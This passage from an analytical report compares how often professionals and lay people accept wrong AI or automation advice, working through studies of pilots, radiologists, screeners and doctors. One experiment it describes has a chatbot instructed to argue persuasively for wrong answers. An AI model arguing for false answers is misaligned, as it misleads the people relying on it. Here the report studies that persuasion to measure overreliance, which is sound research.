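*o* should be higher when the AI makes fewer errors, even among careful people. When an AI is right 64% of the time, the odds that its advice is right are about 1.8 to 1, and when it is right 99% of the time, they are 99 to 1. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who weighs the evidence correctly should reject advice only when the evidence against it outweighs those odds. With the better AI, that evidence has to be about 56 times as strong. An operator may therefore see the same contradictory reading as a crowd worker and sensibly accept advice that the crowd worker would reject.

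Few experiments study very rare errors. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. The miss was correctly identified by 34% of participants and the false alarm by 67%. If failing to identify an error counts as accepting it, *o* was 0.66 for the miss and 0.33 for the false alarm. Both are above the 0.26 from the fracture study, but watching a feed differs from judging an X-ray in many ways besides the frequency of errors.

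Counting an unnoticed error as accepted makes sense when the automation acts unless someone steps in, but it can overstate *o* when people give their own answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made about a quarter of the scores wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct scores. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they did not adopt most of the errors they missed. The low catch rate also shows that even experts can miss errors that occur often. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

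Marquez and Ramirez, in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, varied the frequency of failures directly. Ten instrument-rated pilots each flew 32 simulated moon landings at NASA's Ames Research Center. For five of them a thruster or the radar failed on 25% of landings, and for the other five on 75%. The pilots who had more failures were better at detecting and diagnosing them, whether they flew by hand or the automation did. This supports the expected direction, but each group had only five pilots, and the "low" rate was one landing in four. The failures were equipment faults, and the automation itself never gave a wrong indication, so the experiment does not measure *o*.

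An AI's error rate can differ greatly between its alarms and its all-clears, and a single overall rate doesn't show this difference. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* gives counts for 33,819 X-ray images that both security inspectors and a detection model had judged, with an expert's second opinion as the standard. The model was wrong on about 16% of images overall. It rejected 13,240 images, 37% of them wrongly, and cleared 20,579, 1.6% of them wrongly. The 1.6% figure may be too low, because the counts include no images that both the inspector and the model wrongly cleared.

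Inspectors who worked with such a model would soon learn that its alarms are often false but its all-clears are almost never wrong. They would probably accept a small share of the false alarms and a large share of the wrong all-clears. An experiment in which advice is wrong equally often in both directions could therefore overstate *o* for alarms and understate it for all-clears. The analyst should estimate *o*, *a* and *u* separately for alarms and all-clears, because accepting a wrong all-clear lets a weapon through.

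Targets can also be rarer in the operator's task than in the experiment. In the screening experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, half the bags held a weapon, a far higher proportion than at an airport. They argue that changing this proportion affects how readily people report a target but not how well they can tell targets from harmless objects. Even so, the effect on misses can be large. The average scores for certified screeners working without the aid imply that they missed about 24% of targets and objected to about 6% of harmless bags. If they became reluctant enough to report a target that they objected to only 1.6% of harmless bags, they would miss about 44% of targets with no loss of ability.

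Evidence from real checkpoints is more reassuring. Airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags during ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average, and that earlier studies found rates of 80% to 90%. A miss rate of 12% is half the estimate from the experiment, even though weapons should be much rarer at work. But the experiment used different images, and some projected weapons look artificial enough for screeners to recognise them as tests, the problem the paper investigates. Checkpoint results are a better source for unaided error rates than a laboratory test with a weapon in every second bag, provided the analyst allows that they may be too optimistic, but they do not show how often screeners would accept a wrong all-clear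 from an AI.

### Feedback and length of exposure

People can adjust to an AI's real accuracy only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The studies typically had one session and no practice cases, with a median of 30 main cases. Only 10 of the 74 gave feedback in any condition on whether answers were right.

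Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI to the better of the two working alone. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback it did better by 0.30, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. The estimated difference between the two situations was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. However, none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, and the estimate with both features rests on 24 results, so other differences between studies could explain the pattern. The comparison also measures overall performance rather than *o*.

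In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned feedback at random in an experiment with 420 psychology students. Each student first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Some then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a chosen answer. It argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, which was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, it always argued for the wrong answer.

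| The chatbot's first four answers | Persuaded on the fifth question, with feedback | Persuaded on the fifth question, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant, so seeing four wrong answers did not detectably make students less likely to be misled by the fifth. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad chatbot and trust the good one, and two thirds of them were then misled when the good one was wrong. Operators mostly work with AI that is usually right, so prompt feedback could raise *o* on the rare error, even though it improves their decisions overall.

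The form of the advice also mattered. Other students in the same experiment received a one-line answer with no argument. This persuaded 17% of them on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Most crowd studies also show a short recommendation, so their *o* may be too low for an operator whose AI can give arguments for its answer.

Operators often get feedback on only one kind of AI error. If an AI wrongly flags a bag for a baggage screener, someone opens the bag and finds nothing, but if it wrongly clears a bag, the screener may never find out. Operators in this position will learn to discount alarms much faster than all-clears. A crowd study that shows participants the right answer after every case will not reproduce this difference.

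Long exposure can make the problem worse. In the monitoring experiment by Sibley and colleagues, trust fell among people who noticed an automation failure and rose among those who did not. A missed failure looks like another success, so *o* could rise steadily over months of shifts, though a 40-minute experiment can't show how far. If a crowd paper reports results case by case, the analyst can check whether *o* was still changing at the end of the session. If it was, the session average is a poor estimate of *o* for an operator who has worked a hundred shifts.

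### Time pressure and other information

The same time limit puts more pressure on beginners than on experts. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave everyone 20 seconds per bag. On a 20-point scale, students rated the time pressure at about 12, while certified screeners rated it at about 7. An analyst should therefore compare the time available with the time each group needs, because crowd workers with a generous limit may still be as rushed as professionals working under time pressure.

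In the fracture study, van Maanen and colleagues sent participants messages to hurry after delays of varying length. They model a decision as gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold produces faster decisions and more errors. If hurrying only lowers the threshold, both *o* and *u* should rise, but if people save time by accepting advice unchecked, *o* rises and *u* falls. Neither experiment varied the time allowed, so an analyst cannot use either to calculate how much to adjust the error rates for time pressure.

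Operators usually have more information than the eight facts in a census profile. A second source of information should lower *o*, but only if it stays reliable when the AI fails. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control, with one aid that did more of the decision-making and another that did less. It concludes that providing both could help when only the more automated aid fails, but could do harm when both fail. An analyst studying a plant should trace where the AI gets its data, because if the AI and the control room display read the same sensor, the display can't reveal that the sensor has failed.

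When people see the advice also matters. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* reports an experiment in which participants watched contestants on the television show *Golden Balls* and predicted whether they would cooperate. An algorithm flagged some of the videos, and participants relied on the flags significantly more when they saw them before the video than after it. In many crowd studies, participants give a first answer before they see the advice. If the operator's screen shows the AI's diagnosis together with the first alarm, the value of *o* from those studies is probably too low.

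### Scoring tasks for complexity

A feature-by-feature comparison leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, tried to make it more systematic. They adapted an older theory of task complexity to score the decision tasks in 127 papers on human-AI decision making from 2019 to 2022. The scheme has three dimensions:

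- Component complexity depends on how many separate pieces of information the task requires.
- Coordinative complexity depends on how many steps it takes.
- Dynamic complexity depends on whether the information or the steps change while the person works.

By these definitions, the income task has eight pieces of information, very few steps and no change over time. Diagnosing a leak in a reactor involves dozens of readings, a procedure with many steps, and values that change while the crew decides. The fracture task, although medical, is much closer to the income task than to diagnosing the leak.

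There is some evidence that such differences affect reliance. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people and AI together did worse when each case had more features, and another in which people shown more features struggled to detect the AI's errors. A third experiment found no effect of complexity on performance, apparently because participants learned as they went. High component complexity may therefore raise *o*, though practice could offset the increase.

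Most of the 127 papers used tasks with low or medium component complexity. The highly complex tasks tended to involve more risk and require expertise, so a crowd study that matches control-room work in complexity will be hard to find. The scheme also deliberately ignores the ability of the person doing the task, and it has an acknowledged difficulty accounting for stakes. It doesn't convert a difference in complexity into a difference in *o*. An analyst can use it to choose the closest of several crowd studies, or to reject a study with a static task when the operator's readings change by the minute.

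## Comparing how much weight professionals and lay people give to AI advice

A professional may be less willing than a crowd worker to act on the same recommendation in the same case. If so, other things being equal, a crowd study's *o* is too high for operators and its *u* is too low. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured how far people move towards advice, whether it was right or wrong.

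The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone puts the chance that a carmaker will reach its sales target at 60% and then sees advice of 20%, revising to 52% gives a weight of 0.20 and revising to 44% gives 0.40. If the advice comes from one random peer, people do best on average with a weight of about 0.5, since averaging two guesses cancels some of the error. Advice that already averages hundreds of guesses should get a weight close to 1.

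### National security professionals and Mechanical Turk workers

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 301 Mechanical Turk workers with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone answered four questions, saw advice on each and answered again. They guessed a man's weight from a photograph and gave the probability of three events:

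- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016.
- A North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- The United Kingdom would formally start to leave the EU before July 2017.

Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. The numbers were the same in both cases.

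The professionals gave advice 0.60 standard deviations less weight than the lay people did, across both labels. Lay people gave the same number more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, while the professionals heavily discounted advice from either source.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) summarises the weights for algorithmic advice as 0.15 to 0.30 for the professionals and 0.35 to 0.45 for lay people. The two ranges come from different experiments, so they don't establish that professionals take about half as much advice. The lay range matches three earlier experiments with other participants, whose mean weights were 0.45 for the photograph, 0.37 for song rankings and 0.38 for predictions of romantic attraction. Two more lay experiments in Logg and colleagues' paper gave 0.50 and 0.34. For the 301 workers who answered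 the same questions as the professionals, Logg and colleagues plot the weights as bars without stating the values, and they state only that the professionals' weights were below 0.30. The photograph allows the fairest comparison of stated figures, because the earlier lay participants saw the same picture and the same advice as the professionals. The lay participants' mean weight was 0.45, and the professionals' was below 0.30.

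Logg and colleagues also conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, which here runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Tesla missed the 80,000 mark, so a person who stayed at 52% would score 0.54 and one who moved to 44% would score 0.39. Across the three forecasts, lay people scored better than professionals when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about the same when it was labeled as human.

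This loss of accuracy is less certain than the difference in weight. It rests on three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them, giving a 12% chance to cyber sanctions that came on 29 December 2016, two days before the deadline. Anyone who started at 60% on that question did better by ignoring the advice. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on the United Kingdom and 1.55 on sanctions. Its average of 0.68 was worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statistical evidence that the label affected the two groups' accuracy differently was also fairly weak (p = 0.042).

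### Dermatologists and family doctors

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) tested lay people and professionals with the same design. In the main lay experiments, 436 people recruited through Prolific each did one of four tasks with two possible answers. In a fifth task, 37 dermatologists decided from photographs whether to biopsy skin lesions. Participants set a slider between the two answers, saw the advice, and set the slider again. The table shows how often they moved it by at least 3.5% of its width.

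| Task | Participants | Moved after AI advice | Moved after human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the city in a photograph | 94 lay people | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Name the period of a painting | 147 lay people | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Judge income from census facts | 98 lay people | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Spot sarcasm in online comments | 97 lay people | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Decide whether to biopsy a lesion | 37 dermatologists | 29.7% | 29.8% |

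The dermatologists used AI advice less often than any of the lay groups, but only slightly less often than the people judging sarcasm. The rate of use varied by 20 points across the lay tasks, far more than the gap between the sarcasm and biopsy tasks. Only the dermatologists judged lesions, and they did not judge paintings, so the difference in tasks alone could explain why they used the advice less often.

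Vodrahalli and colleagues put more emphasis on the similarities between the two groups. In their model, people first decide whether to use advice and then how far to change their answer. The AI label changed how often lay people used the advice, but not how far they then changed their answers. Similarly, dermatologists with more years in practice used advice less often, but experience had no clear effect on how far they changed their answers. If the model put experience on the same standardised scale as its other continuous variables, an extra 8.6 years multiplied the odds of using the advice by about 0.43. A dermatologist who used 30% of the advice would then use about 16% after those extra years.

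On this model, a gap in average weight may mostly reflect how often people ignore advice altogether. Suppose professionals use 30% of the advice they see, lay people use 50%, and both groups move 80% of the way toward the advice when they use it. Their average weights are 0.24 and 0.40, close to the midpoints of the two ranges Pálfi and colleagues give. An analyst with access to the raw data should therefore compare both the averages and the share of advice each group ignored.

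Pálfi and colleagues' own experiment is the clearest counterexample to the idea that professionals discount AI advice. They gave 157 British general practitioners 20 written descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease, saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could then revise their own. On average, they gave the calculator's estimate a weight of 0.54, higher than any of the lay averages for algorithmic advice in Logg and colleagues' paper. Few responses were near that average. Doctors ignored the calculator in 29% of responses and adopted its figure exactly in 27%.

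Pálfi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students with no medical training set drug doses for hypothetical intensive care patients. The students received good advice and could watch the patients' vital signs respond, but they gave the advice a weight of only 0.25. In these two medical studies, professionals gave advice more than twice the weight that lay people did, the reverse of the national security result. The tasks and the advice differed, so this ratio is no more usable than the national security one. The doctors had also volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms, which may have attracted people who like algorithms.

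Other comparisons are similarly mixed. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did. But the certified airport screeners in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment agreed with their aid more often than students did, probably because they could see for themselves when it was right. Digital Health Insights reports a July 2026 study in which doctors tended to trust AI over results that contradicted it. This doesn't fit the idea that professionals generally discount AI, though a study of doctors alone cannot show how they differ from lay people.

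### Why professionals might discount advice

Professionals may have good reason to discount advice, because they know things that the adviser does not. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), a review based on 120 articles, finds that people use advice more when the adviser has more expertise than they do. Professionals working in their own field will often see the adviser as having little or no more expertise than they have.

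Special knowledge does not seem to fully explain the discount, because the national security professionals also discounted advice on questions outside their field. They did so when guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph and when making the Tesla forecast, two tasks that Logg and colleagues chose because they expected neither group to feel expert on them. This looks more like a general habit of relying on their own judgement.

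Overconfidence could produce such a habit. The general practitioners changed their estimates less when they had given a narrower range around the first one. This does not prove that professionals are overconfident, since a doctor who is sure of an estimate may be right. Lay people also favour their own answers. When participants in another of Logg and colleagues' experiments chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions and let them revise their answers after seeing another player's. Weaker players tended to lose more by sticking to their first evaluation instead of following good advice. Experts are therefore not alone in sticking to their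 own answers, and doing so tends to harm them less when they know more.

The national security sample also differed from the lay sample in ways unrelated to expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, and their average age was 46, compared with 39 for the lay group. These differences probably matter little, because neither gender nor age predicted how much weight lay people gave to the algorithm in the first photograph experiment. A more serious concern is that the professionals may not have been experts at forecasting. They rated how often they made forecasts at work on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), and their average was only 3.7.

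Professional identity might make people resist AI in particular. PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* describes four studies in which advisers, including financial advisers, were less motivated to work with clients who had also consulted an AI. They minded this more than when clients had consulted another human adviser, and the researchers attribute the reaction to professional identity. However, being reluctant to work with a client is different from rejecting advice on a case. If identity caused the discounting, professionals should use AI advice less than human advice, but the dermatologists used both equally often. Their human adviser was anonymous, so they might still have preferred a colleague they knew.

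Distrust of AI as a source would produce the same gap between AI and human advice, and lay people do show it. In the sarcasm task, participants generally thought people would do better than AI, and they used AI advice less often than human advice. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes health and finance scenarios in which participants moved further towards a human expert's advice than towards an AI's. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the human advice came from other participants or forecasters, which may be why lay people there preferred the algorithm. Distrust could also grow on the job, since Baines and colleagues report that people hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. Operators will have seen their system fail, whereas the national security professionals got no feedback on the algorithm.

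A general preference for one's own judgement fits the national security results best, and it could also explain why the dermatologists treated AI and human advice equally. The results for general practitioners show that people do not always favour their own judgement over a validated tool that they think well of. Most of the practitioners had a positive view of cancer risk calculators before the study began. Employers can also require staff to use AI advice, as at the advertising company that Ogawa and colleagues studied, where designers had to work with the AI's scores whatever they thought of them. Before adjusting a crowd figure, an analyst should therefore find out what operators think of the system and whether plant rules require them to follow it.

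### Lower uptake and the error rate

An operator who ignores more advice is not necessarily safer. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer in a share *q* of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise gives their own answer, which is wrong in a share *h* of cases. Then:

*o* = *q* + (1 − *q*)·*h*

*u* = (1 − *q*)·*h*

A lower *q* reduces *o* and raises *u*. Putting both into the error formula gives:

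P(error) = *q*·(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)·*h*

The overall error rate is therefore a weighted average of the AI's error rate and the person's own. Giving the AI's advice less weight lowers the overall rate only if the person makes fewer errors than the AI.

The dermatologists were wrong in 32.4% of cases before they saw the AI's advice, and the AI was wrong in 16.7%. The table applies the formulas to these dermatologists and to a hypothetical specialist who is wrong in 10% of cases.

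| Share of advice adopted (*q*) | Dermatologists' *o* | Dermatologists' *u* | Dermatologists' total error | Specialist's total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 29% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 26% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 20% | 15% |

With AI advice, the real dermatologists' error rate fell to 26%, as in the middle row, but it would have been about 17% if they had accepted every recommendation. Discounting the advice therefore led them to make more errors, though it would be sensible for the specialist. The formulas assume that people do not choose which advice to adopt and that their own errors are equally common whether the AI is right or wrong. A professional who can recognise some of the wrong advice would do better than the table shows.

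The increase in *u* matters most when the AI is very accurate. If it is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, lowering *o* from 0.60 to 0.40 prevents two errors, while raising *u* by 0.01 adds about ten. An analyst who lowers a crowd study's *o* because professionals discount advice must therefore also raise its *u*. Professionals sometimes take more advice than lay people, so the calculation should include a case with higher uptake too.

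Expert opinion may not narrow that range much. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for research on judgement and decision making, to predict the results of the romantic attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected lay people to give an algorithm 0.14 less weight than human advisers, but the participants had given it 0.11 more.

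## Comparing how often professionals and lay people are misled

A professional who discounts most advice may still accept wrong recommendations if those are the ones that look plausible to someone with professional training. The ideal comparison would give professionals and lay people the same wrong advice on the same cases and count the errors. Few experiments do this, so most evidence comes from different groups doing similar tasks, or from professionals with different amounts of training doing the same task.

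### Students and pilots with a faulty cockpit aid

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid failed to report it. A commission error is following an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If the absence of an alert counts as advice to do nothing, both errors fit the definition of *o*, because in both cases the person follows wrong advice.

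*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

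| Type of event | Number of events | Average errors with the aid | Average errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid silent when the student should act | 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Aid gives a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| Aid correct | 88 | 4.97 (6%) | 16.15 (18%) |

With both kinds of wrong advice combined, *o* was 0.53 and *u* was 0.06. The aid still helped overall, cutting errors from about 16 to about 11 per 100 events. But students without the aid missed almost none of the six events that it failed to flag, so it caused nearly all of the omissions among students who had it. The omission rate is slightly low, because Skitka counted any response to these events as noticing them, even a wrong one.

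The report's discussion gives the students' accuracy on the silent events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 errors in six implies 59%. The total of 88.67 correct responses also fits 59%. The 65% may be a mistake, since it matches the error rate on wrong instructions.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays instead of dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert, though they said afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to justify a shutdown.

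On these figures, the pilots' commission rate was close to 100% and the students' was 65%, but the tasks were only loosely related. The students pressed a button six times in a simplified simulation, while the pilots had to decide about an engine that might be failing. Waiting to confirm an engine fault can be dangerous, so a pilot has a reason to act first that a student watching a gauge does not. The students also had a guarantee that their other instruments were right, which no pilot has in a real aircraft. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio between the two groups' error rates. They do weaken the assumption that professionals will catch a false alarm more often than students when the alarm seems to demand urgent action.

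*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors with it. Participants reported how accountable they felt, so careful people may simply have been more likely to feel accountable.

### Whether a colleague or a warning helps

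Operators often work in crews, so an error rate from crowdworkers working alone could overestimate theirs. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the same simulated task for four flights, either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The students made omission errors on 31% of the silent events and commission errors on 54% of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either rate.

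Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study of real pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias, though it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. An analyst should therefore be cautious about lowering *o* just because there is a second operator, particularly if that person has other work to do.

The same experiment varied what the students learned beforehand about the aid. All knew that it could be wrong. Some heard only that they could check its instructions, others that they must, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

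| What the students learned | Commission errors, out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| They could check instructions | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check instructions | 3.31 | 55% |
| They must check, and people tend to make these errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the last group made significantly fewer commission errors than the others, and the briefing did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect. A student who knows about commission errors can check an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts a check when the aid gives no instruction.

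*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that automation bias affects both naive and expert participants and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since 43% is still a high error rate. But the briefing cut the rate by about 21 percentage points, which is too much for an analyst to ignore. If operators learn about the known failures of their AI and crowd workers did not, the crowd study's *o* for false alarms may be too high even if expertise makes no difference.

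### Radiologists and other doctors reading chest X-rays

A better test of expertise gives everyone the same cases. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. The study had no lay group, so it compares more specialised professionals with less specialised ones.

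Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a proposed diagnosis, and then gave a final diagnosis. The proposed diagnosis was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each doctor. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice appeared with the X-ray, so the doctors did not commit to their own diagnosis first.

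Gaube and colleagues report how many doctors answered both wrong-advice cases incorrectly and how many answered both correctly. The rest must have answered exactly one incorrectly, which makes it possible to calculate *o*.

| Result on the two wrong-advice cases | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses wrong | 38 (28%) | 53 (42%) |
| One diagnosis wrong | 61 (44%) | 52 (41%) |
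| Neither diagnosis wrong | 39 (28%) | 22 (17%) |
| Overreliance rate (*o*) | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Underreliance rate (*u*) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The values of *u* come from a second result, that radiologists were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38%. These figures fit the paper's regression results only if they are percentage-point differences, which puts accuracy with right advice at about 90% for radiologists and 75% for the others.

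Extra training was therefore associated with a much lower *u* but only a somewhat lower *o*. The other doctors' *u* was 2.6 times the radiologists', and their *o* was 1.25 times as high. The gap in *o* is 13 points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 21 points if each doctor counts as an independent observation. The certified airport screeners in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment also had a far lower *u* than students, but the experiment didn't yield a separate *o* for false alarms.

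Adjusting both rates by the same factor can give badly wrong estimates. With advice that was right three times in four, the total error rate was about 34% for the other doctors and 20% for the radiologists, a ratio of 1.74. An analyst who estimated the radiologists' *o* by dividing the other doctors' 0.62 by this ratio would get 0.36, well below the actual 0.50. The ratio of the totals exaggerates how well the radiologists resisted wrong advice, because most of their advantage was in cases where the advice was right.

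The choice of cases may explain why the specialists' advantage was smaller there. In two of the eight X-rays, the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where readers often miss things. Accuracy on these depended heavily on whether the advice was right. A radiologist who overlooks such an area sees nothing in the image to suggest that the advice is wrong. Wrong advice may do the most harm where professionals already make mistakes, and a study that uses obvious AI errors would not show this.

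The experiment also had no group of doctors without advice, so the 13-point gap combines the effect of wrong advice with the difference in ordinary diagnostic skill. The radiologists in the sample were mostly early in their careers, and all participants worked on a web page with no patient at risk. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this format could have led doctors to take less care than they would at work.

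Gaube and colleagues also classify doctors as susceptible to wrong advice if they got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong. With only two cases per doctor, chance alone would put many people in this category. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. The actual shares were both 28%. For the other doctors, the same calculation predicts that 39% would get both wrong, and 42% did. The data therefore give only weak evidence that some doctors are much easier to mislead than others, and none of the personal characteristics measured predicted which doctors would be misled more easily. This is a reason to be wary of any plan to make a system safe by screening out susceptible operators.

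The radiologists' 0.50 is higher than the 0.26 for crowd workers in van Maanen and colleagues' fracture study, but the gap does not show that lay people read X-rays more safely. That study used easy fractures and asked people only to agree or disagree.

### What professionals say about the advice

Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it carried an AI label, while the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not measurably protect them from being misled by it.

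The radiologists were also better at sensing that something was wrong. Wrong advice lowered their quality ratings by about 1.0 points and the other doctors' by about 0.4, but the radiologists still gave a wrong diagnosis in half of the cases with wrong advice. The pilots who shut down an engine and then said that the alert was insufficient showed a similar gap between judgement and action. Asking operators whether they trust their AI is easy and may help to explain how much advice they take, but their answers are a poor basis for lowering *o*.

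### Why the meta-analysis does not settle the matter

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from the 106 experiments, which appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. The type of participant, such as doctors or crowd workers, did not significantly affect either comparison. If expertise made a large difference, it might be expected to appear across this many experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to participant type.

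That may be good advice for someone trying to design a better combination of people and AI. It does not follow that doctors and crowd workers make errors equally often. Vaccaro and colleagues measure each effect as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. Two groups can have the same *g* and very different error rates, as in this invented example:

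| Group | Error rate alone | Error rate with AI | Spread (standard deviation) | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 40% | 30% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| Professionals | 10% | 8% | 4 points | 0.5 |

Even equal total error rates would leave room for different values of *o*, because a higher *u* can offset a lower *o*.

The groups also did different tasks, with doctors in these experiments mostly judging medical cases and crowd workers judging things like hotel reviews. Researchers tend to avoid tasks that are much too hard or too easy for their participants, which could make the two groups look alike even if the doctors would do far better on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that mixing samples of doctors, crowd workers and students limits how far the effect sizes can be compared.

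Finally, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no difference when the underlying results vary this much. In the comparison with the better of the two, about 98% of the variation came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. That much variation could easily hide a moderate effect of expertise.

The result did depend on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. It is therefore more useful for an analyst to ask whether operators outperform the AI on the task in question than whether they are professionals.

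### Specialists who do worse than the AI

Professionals are not always more accurate than the AI, even in their own specialty. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues asked eight practising radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer from 75 MRI scans. The radiologists made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Checked against biopsy results, they were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time.

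At least a month later, the same radiologists saw a summary of how they, the AI and the two combined had performed. They then diagnosed 100 scans, half repeated from the first round, with the AI's answer visible from the start. This time they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the AI. Seeing the AI's answer first led them to follow it more often, but on the repeated scans their ability to distinguish scans with cancer from those without barely changed (the area under the curve was 0.711 in the first round and 0.708 in the second).

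Chen and colleagues conclude that the radiologists relied on the AI too little, as crowd workers had in earlier studies. The evidence is stronger in the second round, because the AI's advantage over the assisted radiologists was not statistically significant in the first. Their conclusion also fits the meta-analysis, since the AI did better than the radiologists alone, and the radiologists using it did worse than the AI alone.

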